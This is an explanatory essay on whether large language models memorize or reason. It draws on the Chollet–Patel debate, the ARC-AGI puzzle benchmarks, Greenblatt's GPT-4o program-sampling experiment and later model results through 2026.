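# Memorization and reasoning in neural networks: a sharp divide or a continuum?

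## What memorization, generalization and reasoning mean in this dispute

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve many problems that seem to require reasoning, and researchers disagree about how much of that success comes from recall. In June 2024 François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that these models mostly retrieve small programs stored during training and do not work out new ones. Patel answered that generalization is a matter of degree, that the models already generalize to some extent, and that people also drill and reuse templates. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument that month in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, after an experiment on Chollet's puzzles.

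### What training puts into a network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting these weights when the network makes mistakes. A large language model (LLM) is first trained on text. The network takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, which is a word or part of one. The training software checks which piece came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. It repeats this across an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train the model further on following instructions and on problems with checkable answers. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

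No engineer decides what each weight will hold. During training, a model may store a sentence word for word if it recurs in thousands of documents, and it may also store a procedure such as carrying the one in addition. But its capacity is limited. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. The text is about two hundred times larger than the model, so the model cannot simply be a copy of it.

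Memorization means storing something from training and reusing it. *SoK*, a survey of the subject (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), includes word-for-word text, facts and algorithms among the things a model can memorize. A model can store an algorithm as a description, which lets it recite the steps of long division, or as a behaviour, which lets it divide. "It memorized that" can therefore mean that the model stored the answer or that it stored the method, which are very different criticisms.

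Generalization is success on cases that were not in the training data. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) grades it by how far it extends. Local generalization covers new examples of a familiar task when the training data contains many similar examples. For instance, a program trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can sort photographs it has not seen. Broad generalization covers a whole family of tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before.

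A test case can thus be new and still be close to the training data. There is no agreed way to measure this distance. It depends on what the training data contained, which developers often don't disclose, and further training can reduce it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how this could happen with a puzzle test. A developer could have a model generate puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the resulting reasoning, and repeat the process until millions of puzzles cover the area densely. A secret test puzzle would then closely resemble puzzles from the training data, even though the model had never seen it.

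### A puzzle with three cells

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, typically two to five (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*), and one input grid without its output. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people see as colours. An unstated rule turns each input into its output. The solver has to find the rule and build the missing grid from scratch, including working out its size. One wrong cell fails the attempt. The rules draw on things small children know about, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the designers try to make every puzzle unlike the others. Version 3, from 2026, replaces the pairs with small games that come without instructions.

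Full-sized grids are awkward to work through in prose. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, built a set of puzzles only one row high, and a row of three cells is enough here. The digits stand for colours, with 0 as the empty background:

```
1 0 0  →  0 0 1
1 2 0  →  0 2 1
3 0 4  →  ?
```

The first pair fits more than one rule, such as sliding everything to the right or mirroring the row. The second pair rules out sliding, which would turn 1 2 0 into 0 1 2, not the 0 2 1 shown. So the rule is mirroring, and the answer is 4 0 3. But "slide to the right and reverse the order of the coloured cells" also fits both pairs, and it gives 0 4 3. Two examples never determine a rule by logic alone. Mirroring is the better choice because it is simpler. Chollet's original scoring allowed three attempts partly because a puzzle may be slightly ambiguous.

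An LLM given this puzzle has the demonstrations in its prompt, and its weights do not change while it answers. Picking up a task from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates recognizing a task already learned in training from learning a new mapping. A model shown film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative" may recognize the task and do well even if the labels on the examples are wrong. If the mapping was not in its training data, the examples have to be right, because the model can learn the mapping only from them. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction based on whether the task itself, rather than the particular example, was in the training data. A model that infers "mirror" from two pairs may have recognized a familiar task or learned a new one.

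### Four ways to reach an answer

Suppose four systems are given the row 3 0 4. The simplest is a lookup table, which stores the grids it has seen with their answers and returns 4 0 3 only if 3 0 4 is on the list. With ten symbols there are just 1,000 possible three-cell rows, so an engineer could list them all, and the table would never make a mistake on three cells. But it could not answer a row of four, and there are too many full-size grids to list, since 30 by 30 grids alone have 10^900 possibilities. Even a complete table would not count as generalizing by the standard of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where Chollet argues that a program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possibility does not generalize, because it never meets anything new.

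A system that learned and stored a "mirror" procedure during training needs no list. It can reverse 3 0 4 to get 4 0 3 without having seen that row before, and it could do the same for a row of thirty numbers. Chollet calls learned transformations of this sort, stored in an LLM's weights, "vector programs." The system still has to work out from the demonstrations that it should mirror the row, and if it has many stored procedures, choosing the right one may be a good part of solving the task.

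If the demonstrations are instead 3 0 0 → 0 0 7 and 3 2 0 → 0 2 7, neither mirroring nor recolouring is enough alone. A system that has stored both functions, but not their combination, can chain them by mirroring the row and then turning every 3 into a 7, which makes 3 0 4 into 4 0 7. Building a procedure for the task at hand is called program synthesis, and the simplest method is to try combinations until one reproduces all the demonstrations. The number of combinations grows fast. Xu and colleagues mention one ARC solver with 15 functions and a competition winner with 42. Leaving aside the settings that each function takes, 42 functions allow 1,764 chains of two steps and more than three million of four. Chollet and colleagues designed much of ARC-AGI-2 around such combinations of known rules.

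The hardest case is a rule that needs an operation the system lacks. For example, the demonstrations 1 0 0 → 1 1 1 and 2 5 0 → 2 2 2 follow the rule of copying the first cell across the row, so 3 0 4 becomes 3 3 3. No sequence of mirrorings and fixed recolourings can do this, because 0 would have to become 1 in the first pair and 2 in the second.

Whether the system is stuck depends on how finely its stored operations are divided. If it also holds "read a cell", "write a cell" and "repeat", it can build copying by combining them. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes the trade-off for solvers that search. A small custom language of grid operations makes the search easier but cannot express every puzzle, while a general language such as Python can express them all but makes the search much harder. An operation is missing only relative to a particular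 store, and nobody has a full list of the operations an LLM stores. Hartmann and colleagues consider a full account of what a model's weights hold infeasible.

People disagree about where in this series reasoning begins. Chollet was willing to let Patel call running a stored template reasoning, but the ability he cares about starts later, when no stored program fits and the solver has to assemble one. Other researchers credit models with reasoning earlier in the series. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced which training documents most influenced the answers of two LLMs. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions but usually not to simple mathematical ones, for which many of them showed how to solve that kind of problem with formulae or code. The paper concludes that the models' approach is unlike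 retrieval and closer to a general strategy drawn from many worked procedures. Chollet could accept these measurements and still argue that using a stored method is a form of retrieval.

A right answer does not reveal which of these things happened. Morris and colleagues use the question "What is 2^100?", whose 31-digit answer a model may have seen in training or may compute. They handle the problem by subtraction:

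memorization of an example = bits needed to write it down with a reference model's help − bits needed with the help of both the reference model and the trained model

The reference model represents general patterns in the data, so the difference measures the information the trained model holds about that example in particular. A random string of 100 binary digits takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model. If the trained model can reproduce the string, encoding it with that model takes close to zero bits, and nearly all 100 bits count as memorized. A reference model that can do arithmetic already shortens the encoding of the line about 2^100, so the difference is small.

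An easier check is to alter the question, as in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026). If a model works out its answer, a small change in the question's meaning should change the answer, but a change in wording alone should not. If 3 0 4 in the puzzle became 3 0 5, a model that had memorized the answer would still give 4 0 3, while one using a mirror procedure would give 5 0 3. This check is good at catching stored answers, but it cannot distinguish a stored procedure from one the model has just built, which is the difference that matters most to Chollet.

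### Three questions inside "divide or continuum?"

Asking whether memorization and reasoning are sharply divided or lie on a continuum raises several separate questions, and an answer to one does not apply to the others.

**Does success fade or collapse as tasks become less familiar?** This question is about scores, such as how accuracy falls when a network trained on mirrored rows of three cells is tested on rows of four, ten and thirty. The shape of the curve depends partly on how answers are marked. If a network gets each cell right 99% of the time, with errors independent of one another, it completes a nine-cell grid correctly about 91% of the time, but a 90-cell grid, roughly the typical size in the original ARC set, only about 40% of the time. All-or-nothing marking can therefore make a mild weakness look like a sudden collapse. Averaging over many types of puzzle can hide a real collapse,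 because the average may fall smoothly even if the network fails suddenly on each type.

**Does a network use one kind of process or two?** A network might have both a partial lookup table and a mirror procedure, and use each for different rows or combine them in a single answer. Researchers can't tell from scores alone, because two processes could produce a smooth decline in scores if the second gradually takes over from the first, and a single process could fail abruptly. They have to look at the weights and at the activity inside the network. The two processes also need not compete. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) cites earlier work in which memorizing rare examples helps a model generalize beyond the most common patterns.

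Chollet and his critics do disagree about whether there is a limit that more training cannot raise. He agreed with Patel that there is a spectrum and that LLMs cover the early part of it. But he claims that a model of this type is a curve fitted to data, which generalizes only locally, however much data is used. That claim is compatible with a gradual decline in scores and with a single process inside the network. Greenblatt, in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes the in-context learning of 2024 models as weak but real, and expects larger models with suitable tools to solve harder tasks.

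"More training" is also ambiguous. It can mean more text or practice at writing out long solutions, which may have different effects. *ARC-AGI-3* treats models with only the basic text training as limited to patterns from their training data, but accepts that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps when they answer, can adapt to tasks further from that data. If the extra training consists of millions of puzzles like those in the test, a higher score may only mean that the training data now resembles the test more closely. Evidence against a ceiling would be success on tasks further from all the training data, including the new puzzles.

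## Chollet's account of stored programs and Patel's case for degrees

### From word arithmetic to vector programs

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, published in October 2023, eight months before his conversation with Patel, Chollet explained what he thinks an LLM stores. He starts from word2vec, a small model that researchers at Google built in 2013. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and training moves the vectors of words that often occur together closer to each other. Adding and subtracting these vectors turned out to give meaningful results. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for royalty and one for gender, with king at (9, 1), man at (2, 1), woman at (2, 8) and queen at (9, 8). King minus man plus woman then gives (9, 8), which is queen. Real vectors have many more numbers, which don't have such clear meanings, and the result only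 lands near the right word. But adding one fixed vector to male nouns led to their female counterparts, and adding another to singulars led to their plurals, although nobody had trained word2vec to do either.

Chollet proposes that an LLM holds the same sort of thing on a much larger scale. Adding a vector is a simple shift, but a network with dozens of layers and billions of weights can store far more complicated transformations, such as rewriting a poem in the style of Shakespeare. He calls these transformations vector programs and thinks an LLM contains millions of them. Each is a function that maps points in the model's space of meanings to other points in the same space, rather than a list of exact instructions like a Python program.

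In Chollet's account, a prompt works like a database query. If a user asks for a poem to be rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, "rewrite this in the style of" is the key that selects the program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. The store is continuous, so a slightly different wording, such as "lyrically rephrase", selects a nearby program that behaves almost the same way. It also allows interpolation: a point between two stored items usually has a meaning between theirs. Users can therefore retrieve more than the model stored during training, though some of it will be wrong. Chollet attributes both generalization and hallucination to interpolation. He calls this account "only a mental model", one of several worth having.

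Two experiments from the same month fit this account well. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) showed models lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and recorded the output of a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They combined these outputs into a single vector and added it partway through the network while the model processed a new word without examples. Over six simple tasks, including opposites, plurals and capital cities, this raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the largest Llama 2 model from 8.2% to 83.8%. The test used only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten examples. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) also found that a model often compresses its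 examples into one vector, which then steers the answer.

Todd and colleagues found that adding the vector in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers a procedure those layers carry out. In that respect it is more like a key to a stored program than the program itself. How such vectors form and encode a task is still poorly understood, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025). Since opposites and capital cities are common in the training data, these experiments are good evidence that LLMs fetch stored functions, but they do not show that LLMs can do nothing more.

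### Fetching a program or building one

Patel put a school math problem to Chollet. In a class of 30 students, one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11, and Patel thought that solving the problem took reasoning. Chollet replied that reasoning can mean two things. One is applying a stored template, which here takes only recognizing the kind of problem and putting in the new numbers. The other is building a new program from pieces of old ones, which he considers much harder.

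Under these definitions, the same problem can call for either ability, depending on what the solver has already learned. A child who knows fractions and subtraction but has never combined them has to build a new method, while a model trained on thousands of similar problems can use one it has already stored.

Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence works the same way. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and built-in knowledge. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough data or hand-written rules. We infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent because nobody is born knowing chess, so the person must have used a general ability to learn it. That inference fails for a chess program, because the intelligence behind its play may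 have been its programmers'.

Chollet was already calling his grades of generalization a spectrum in 2019. In assigning them, he asks whether a situation is new to the developer as well as to the system, since a program with hand-written rules may handle cases it has never processed only because its developer foresaw them.

Patel asked why this should matter if a model has seen nearly everything. Chollet agreed that memorization could automate almost any job that stays the same, but he compared life to a map on which some areas are unexplored and others have changed since the last visit. A traveller could memorize every route only if the map were complete and never changed.

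### The argument for a ceiling

Chollet told Patel that an LLM expresses new programs in terms of pieces it already has because it has to compress what it learns, and he agreed that this is generalization. Patel then asked why the process wouldn't continue to higher and higher levels until it reached the general ability to learn.

Chollet answered that the model is a big parametric curve, a formula whose output varies smoothly with its input and depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Smoothness makes training efficient because the training software can calculate which small change to each weight will reduce the error. But the training examples determine the curve only where they lie. The curve interpolates between them and is unconstrained far from them. It therefore generalizes only locally, and it needs dense examples across the whole range of inputs where people will use it.

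Discrete program search, which tries combinations of operations until one fits the demonstrations, has the opposite strengths. One or two examples can be enough, since an exact rule that fits them may work on every other case. In his 2025 textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet uses sorting as an example. A few lines of Python can sort a list of any length, whereas a network needs a huge amount of data to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs retraining to sort ten.

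Finding those lines is hard because the number of combinations grows so fast and a near miss usually gives little indication of where to search next. Chollet therefore wants to combine the two methods in a search program that uses neural networks to suggest the next step and evaluate partial solutions. Mathematicians do something similar when they have a hunch about the shape of a proof and then work through the steps.

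### Does a curve have to be local?

The fact that a model fits a smooth curve to its data does not by itself show that it can generalize only locally. Suppose ten points lie on the line y = 2x, all with x between 0 and 1. A straight line through them is still right at x = 1,000, but a wavier curve through the same points can be very wrong at x = 2. Both curves are smooth, so how far a model generalizes depends on which curve training finds.

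Chollet accepts part of this, granting in *Deep Learning with Python* that a continuous function can embed a discrete program "to an extent". His claim is then about learning. He holds that for most tasks that need exact steps, either no network of reasonable size will work or training won't find one that does. This may be true, but it is an empirical claim rather than a proof about curves, and his evidence comes from particular models. He reports, for instance, that LLMs add numbers with only about 70% accuracy unless they use a program to do the sum, a figure that later models can overturn.

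Patel suggested that networks may already do some program synthesis. Early layers would work out what the text means, and middle layers would combine stored circuits into whatever the problem needs. "Possibly. Why not?" Chollet replied, but he thought a model that could do this would solve his ARC puzzles. Todd and colleagues provide some direct evidence that stored functions can combine inside a network. When they added the vectors for separate tasks, the sum made the model perform the combined task to some extent. This seems to conflict with the statement in *Deep Learning with Python* that LLMs are "entirely incapable" of composing functions. But the researchers chose which vectors to add, so their result doesn't show that a model will pick the right functions for an unfamiliar problem.

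A more serious problem for the argument is that an LLM can write out intermediate steps. The network runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text, then adds that text to its input and runs again. A long answer therefore comes from applying the same function many times, with the text written so far serving as memory.

Consider 4357 + 8936. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and no training set will cover them densely. In column addition, each step needs only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 possible cases:

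```
7 + 6     = 13   write 3, carry 1
5 + 3 + 1 =  9   write 9, carry 0
3 + 9 + 0 = 12   write 2, carry 1
4 + 8 + 1 = 13   write 13
answer: 13293
```

A network that had only memorized the 200 cases could add numbers of any length if it could also keep track of its place. The procedure as a whole is therefore not local, although each step is as local as Chollet says.

Chollet allows for something like this in *Deep Learning with Python*, where he describes recurrent networks, an older design that applies one transformation in a loop, as slightly more than curves. He still considers them extremely limited, because each step is smooth and they carry information forward as points in a continuous space. The second reason does not apply to written steps, because there is no digit between 3 and 4.

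Chollet's better reply is that column addition is in many textbooks, so a model that runs it is still fetching a program, only a longer one. To build a new program, a model would have to try a sequence of steps, notice that it fails and try another. Chollet counts this as search even when the steps are in ordinary language. His textbook includes it among the methods of "test-time adaptation", which let a system adjust to a problem while working on it. He credits OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from December 2024, with signs of genuine fluid intelligence, and says that LLMs without such methods have none. By 2025, then, he no longer applied his ceiling to every system built from a trained network, only to a network that answers directly.

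### Patel's case and Chollet's replies

Much of Patel's case rests on comparisons with people. He argued that nobody learns mathematics by reading the axioms of set theory. Children spend years on drills in arithmetic, algebra and geometry, which looks a lot like training on many examples. Chollet did not dispute this. He said that building new programs takes building blocks, and that "in order to do effective reasoning, you need memory." But he objected that people are more than their memory and can go beyond it.

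Patel also objected to how Chollet used the word "memorization." If a child can solve any algebra problem, we say the child has learned algebra, but when a model can, Chollet says the model has memorized it. Chollet replied that the word applies to both. A person who learns to add has memorized an algorithm, he said, and most of what people learn in school is memorization. This is consistent, but it makes "memorization" a much weaker criticism, because if mastering algebra is only memorization, a model could do a great deal by memorizing.

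Patel and Chollet disagreed more sharply over Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Patel pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate Kalamang, which was not in its training data, when given a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. He took this as a sign that training on more text makes a model better at learning new things. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a suitable template from its vast training data.

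Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, later tested which parts of the book help. They separated its translated example sentences and word pairs from its grammar explanations and gave each part to a smaller version of Gemini 1.5. They scored the model's translations by how many short runs of letters and words each shared with a reference translation.

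| Material in the prompt | Score, Kalamang to English |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7 |
| Grammar explanations only | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 |

The book's explanations of grammar, which made up about four-fifths of its text, helped the model when it had nothing else but added nothing once it had the examples. A small translation model trained on the book's example sentences translated into Kalamang about as well as Gemini did with the whole book. So Patel was too generous when he described a model that reads a grammar and then more or less speaks the language. Chollet's explanation is incomplete too, because the model may well have learned in training how to translate by analogy with examples, but it can't have learned Kalamang words then.

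Newer models can do more with a description alone. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to several LLMs without giving any sample output. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones, so the familiar way to continue a sentence was often wrong. The models' answers shifted in the direction the rules required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, though performance varied a lot between models. This is strong evidence against the idea that LLMs only reproduce surface patterns of words. Chollet never held that view, and the evidence against him is weaker because the prompt stated the rules, whereas he doubts that LLMs can work out a rule nobody has stated.

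Patel then noted that some people miss easy questions on Raven's matrices, a test with visual patterns, while others get them all right, and that apparently small differences between brains account for the gap. He saw models as moving up the same range of ability. Chollet replied that differences in intelligence are mostly genetic and that no amount of training would turn just anyone into Einstein. He took this to mean that a better architecture matters more than extra data. Patel largely agreed, but said that brain size seems to play some part and that better architectures are part of what people mean by scaling.

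Neither argument is convincing. The people being compared all have the same basic kind of brain, so a smooth range among them doesn't show that LLMs belong on that range. And if small genetic changes to one design can produce an Einstein, that is little reason to think a completely different kind of system is necessary.

Finally, larger models learn new patterns from fewer examples, which is close to Chollet's own definition of intelligence. He said this is because they have more building blocks to reuse. He expected the improvement to continue as long as new material resembles what the model already knows, but said the model would fail on something truly new. He saw GPT-4 as having more skills than its predecessors but the same degree of generalization. This reply requires a way to tell in advance which tasks are truly new. If failure is the only sign of novelty, no result could count against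 him, so he needed a test whose tasks are new by design.

Other researchers disagree more sharply than Chollet and Patel. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that LLMs do "universal approximate retrieval", which people can mistake for reasoning. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that a system can become really good at predicting the next word only by understanding the text.

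### One scale, and a dispute about its upper end

When Patel asked why creativity couldn't be interpolation on a larger scale, Chollet said that interpolation can be creative and added, "It's very much a spectrum between pattern matching and true reasoning." He said that people are never entirely at one end, and that even someone proving a theorem relies on the shape of proofs they have seen before. Patel also raised the idea that intelligence is just memory with many levels of association, since a brain that builds a new program must physically be activating the right circuits. Chollet agreed and called it "a matter of degree".

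Chollet put LLMs and program search on a single scale. Jack Cole, then among the leaders on ARC, had a system near one end. He trained a small LLM on millions of generated puzzles, then trained it a little further on each test puzzle. Chollet described this as a store of millions of vector programs with very shallow recombination. Program-search solvers are at the other end, and they tend to have only 100 to 200 basic operations but search very deeply. "They are the same thing, just different ends of the spectrum," Chollet said, and he expected the best systems to lie somewhere between. A system that searches only shallowly would be limited to local generalization, however large its store.

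The two men disagree about that limit. Patel reported that his more optimistic friends also thought LLMs needed something extra, such as training that rewards lines of reasoning that reach correct answers, but expected it to be fairly easy to add to a large model. Chollet thought the addition was the hard part, saying "It is everything." When o3 appeared six months later, Chollet could point out that progress had come from working on the problem at test time, as he had said it must, and not from size alone. Patel's friends could reply that developers had added this to an LLM quickly.

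## Tests on unfamiliar puzzles, from Greenblatt's 2024 result to 2026

In June 2024 Chollet told Patel that if LLMs could build new programs, "however simple", they should be able to solve ARC, because the solution to any ARC puzzle is a short piece of Python. LLMs mostly failed at the time. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, solved about 5% of the puzzles when it answered directly. Jack Cole's much smaller model reached 35%, but only with extra training on each test puzzle, known as test-time fine-tuning. Chollet said such a model gets 1 or 2% without that step.

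Chollet also said he would change his mind if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the fly to tasks unlike anything in its training data. He thought an LLM that reached 80% on ARC would quite possibly be on the path to general intelligence, provided its developers had not trained it on material meant to anticipate the test. He doubted that this would happen within a year. He considered it legitimate to let a model write and run code, but he saw training it on millions of generated puzzles as cheating. Patel, whose friend Ryan Greenblatt was already working on ARC, expected scores to rise slowly and then sharply, as they had on other tests.

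### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt describes asking GPT-4o for Python programs instead of finished grids. His prompt showed each puzzle as an image and in several text forms, such as a list of the cells that differ between input and output. It also included examples of step-by-step reasoning he had written by hand. GPT-4o made about 5,000 attempts per puzzle, each time reasoning about the rule and writing a program for it. Ordinary software then ran every program on the demonstrations.

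Greenblatt's software then returned the 12 most promising programs to GPT-4o, along with their actual outputs and the correct ones. In the three-cell mirroring puzzle, for instance, a program that slides everything to the right fails on the second pair, so GPT-4o would receive the program's wrong row, 0 1 2, next to the correct one, 0 2 1. GPT-4o wrote about 3,000 revised programs per puzzle this way. The software kept the programs that fit all the demonstrations, ran them on the test input, and submitted the three most common answers.

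Greenblatt's 2024 method solved 50% of 100 public test puzzles, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. On an easier set, where people recruited online average 85%, it solved 72%.

The score was 37% before the revision step. Revision fixed about a fifth of the remaining puzzles, adding 13 points. Generating more programs helped much less, with each doubling adding about 3 points. Greenblatt estimated that his best prompt would need 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50% without revision. Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o could not read the colours in images of grids larger than 12 by 12, and its programs were often off by one cell.

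### What selection can supply

Greenblatt argued that at least one of these three claims must be false:

1. Reaching about 50% on ARC takes at least a little learning on each puzzle.
2. Picking the best of a few thousand programs is not learning.
3. LLMs never learn while they are running.

Greenblatt rejects the claim that LLMs never learn at runtime. He thinks solving the puzzles takes learning, and that it would be unreasonable to count the selection of programs as learning, because picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs wouldn't work. He concludes that the model must learn as it works from the demonstrations.

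A little arithmetic supports him. Choosing one program out of 8,000 supplies at most log₂ 8,000 ≈ 13 bits, as much information as the answers to 13 yes-or-no questions. Suppose a correct program has 100 places where its author could plausibly continue in two ways. Specifying it takes 100 bits, and choosing at random would take about 2^100 attempts. For the right program to turn up about once in 8,000 attempts, the author must choose correctly about 91% of the time at each place, since 0.914^100 ≈ 1/8,000. The selection supplies 13 of the 100 bits, so GPT-4o must supply the other 87. The figure of 100 is invented, but with a longer program the model would have to supply even more.

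Many of those 87 bits come from general knowledge of Python and of what puzzle rules tend to look like. But only the demonstrations distinguish one puzzle from the next, so a model that proposes the right rule for many different puzzles must be using them. This is strong evidence against Chollet's remark to Patel that an LLM's "state is not adapting to the task at hand." It is weaker evidence against his main view, because a model could use the demonstrations to recognize a rule it has already stored. The bit count measures how much the model contributes, but not whether it retrieved a stored program or wrote a new one.

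About 3,000 programs that GPT-4o revised in response to specific mistakes were as effective as more than 90,000 fresh attempts, so the model was making good use of information it could not have stored in training. Greenblatt still called the learning very weak, since otherwise he would not have needed thousands of programs.

### Objections to the experiment

Chollet counts this kind of system as program synthesis guided by an LLM, the approach he had long recommended. That description is fair, but he had told Patel that the hybrid would be "mostly System 2", his term for deliberate search, with networks offering hints. In Greenblatt's system, the search consists of sampling, checking and one round of corrections, and nearly all of the problem-solving comes from the network. If adding a Python interpreter is enough to turn an LLM into a different kind of system, then the claim that LLMs need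 something extra is true, but the addition can be small.

Other critics said that Greenblatt, not GPT-4o, had worked out how to solve ARC. He spent six days on prompts and ways of displaying the grids. With 1,024 programs per puzzle, this work raised his score from 25% with his first prompt to 30% with his best. Reaching 37% with the first prompt would have taken about 43,000 programs per puzzle, roughly ten times as many as with the best. However, he used the same few prompts on every puzzle and did not tune them on the 100 puzzles whose results he reported, so although he supplied the method, GPT-4o had to find each puzzle's rule. But the method would need redesigning for other kinds of problem, and Greenblatt accepts that such effort can raise ARC scores without helping on more realistic tasks.

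GPT-4o may also have seen the answers in training. Chollet had pointed out to Patel that the public puzzles are on GitHub, a code-sharing site that developers use to train models. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that this explained much of his score. ARC Prize later tested his method on its semi-private set, which it doesn't publish but sends to companies' servers during testing. The method scored 43%, the best result on that leaderboard at the time, using fewer programs and two answers per puzzle instead of three. The drop from 50% to 43% is small given the margin of error, so memorized answers can't explain most of the result.

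Greenblatt's claim to a record was less sound. He had compared his 50% with an earlier system's 34%, but that system's score came from a harder, private set. On the public puzzles it had scored about as well as his, and Greenblatt added a correction. Chollet later wrote that basic brute-force enumeration had been able to reach up to 50% years before. If so, a score of 50% doesn't by itself require learning. Greenblatt had anticipated this objection and replied that it applies much less to his method. His reply has merit, because a solver that blindly tried four-step chains of 42 grid functions would cover only about a quarter of one percent of the possible chains in 8,000 attempts.

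### OpenAI's o3 and Chollet's revised view

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 passed Chollet's 80% mark in December 2024. On the semi-private set, it scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle, which cost about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle. Chollet had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

His analysis, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), calls o3 a "genuine breakthrough" that can adapt to tasks it has never encountered. He wrote that LLMs had long lacked the ability to recombine stored programs into new ones, and that OpenAI's reasoning models fixed this. He stood by what he had said about the older models, and maintained that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to these scores.

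OpenAI had not said how o3 worked, but Chollet guessed that it searched through possible chains of written reasoning while another model judged which looked promising. If he was right, o3 differed from the system he had in mind in two ways. First, its steps were written in ordinary language, so a computer couldn't execute them and check the result, and a wrong judgment could go unnoticed. Second, it had learned from reasoning that people had written or labelled, whereas a game-playing program can learn by playing against itself. Greenblatt's much simpler system did have the check that Chollet thought o3 lacked, since it ran every program on the demonstrations.

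It is less clear whether o3 met Chollet's condition about training. OpenAI had trained it on a few hundred ARC puzzles, three-quarters of the public training set. That is far fewer than the millions he had called cheating, but ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare. Chollet said o3 was not general intelligence because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score under 30% on the next version of the test.

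### ARC-AGI-2 and familiarity with the format

o3 did far worse than that on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% in May 2025, although OpenAI had by then released a different version from the one that ARC Prize first tested. The puzzle format had not changed, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training can solve every puzzle in the set. This is some of the best evidence for Chollet's side, because a system with a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules should not have fallen so far when the rules became more complicated.

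But the scores soon recovered. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 31% to 54% when the company Poetiq had it repeatedly check and improve its answers. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%.

Mike Knoop, who runs the prize with Chollet, suspected in the 2025 analysis that some of the rise came from familiarity. Models receive ARC grids as numbers, and the test prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning, using the correct ARC colour for that number. Its training data must have contained a good deal of ARC material, though Knoop could not tell how much this helped. A model that has practised on many similar puzzles may have stored most of what it needs to solve a hidden one, even though knowing the colour code does not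 reveal the puzzle's rule.

CompressARC, also from 2025, is a network with only 76,000 weights and no prior training, so its results are harder to explain by stored knowledge. It starts from random weights for each puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone, and searches for the shortest description that accounts for the grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Chollet had argued that a curve fitted by gradual adjustment needs dense examples, but CompressARC sometimes found a rule from a handful, which counts against a strict version of his argument. It solved only about 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which fits the view that such methods are limited.

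ARC Prize also runs an offline competition, in which programs work on hidden puzzles without internet access and on limited hardware. The winner in 2025 scored 24%. In the results of December 4, 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% target (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

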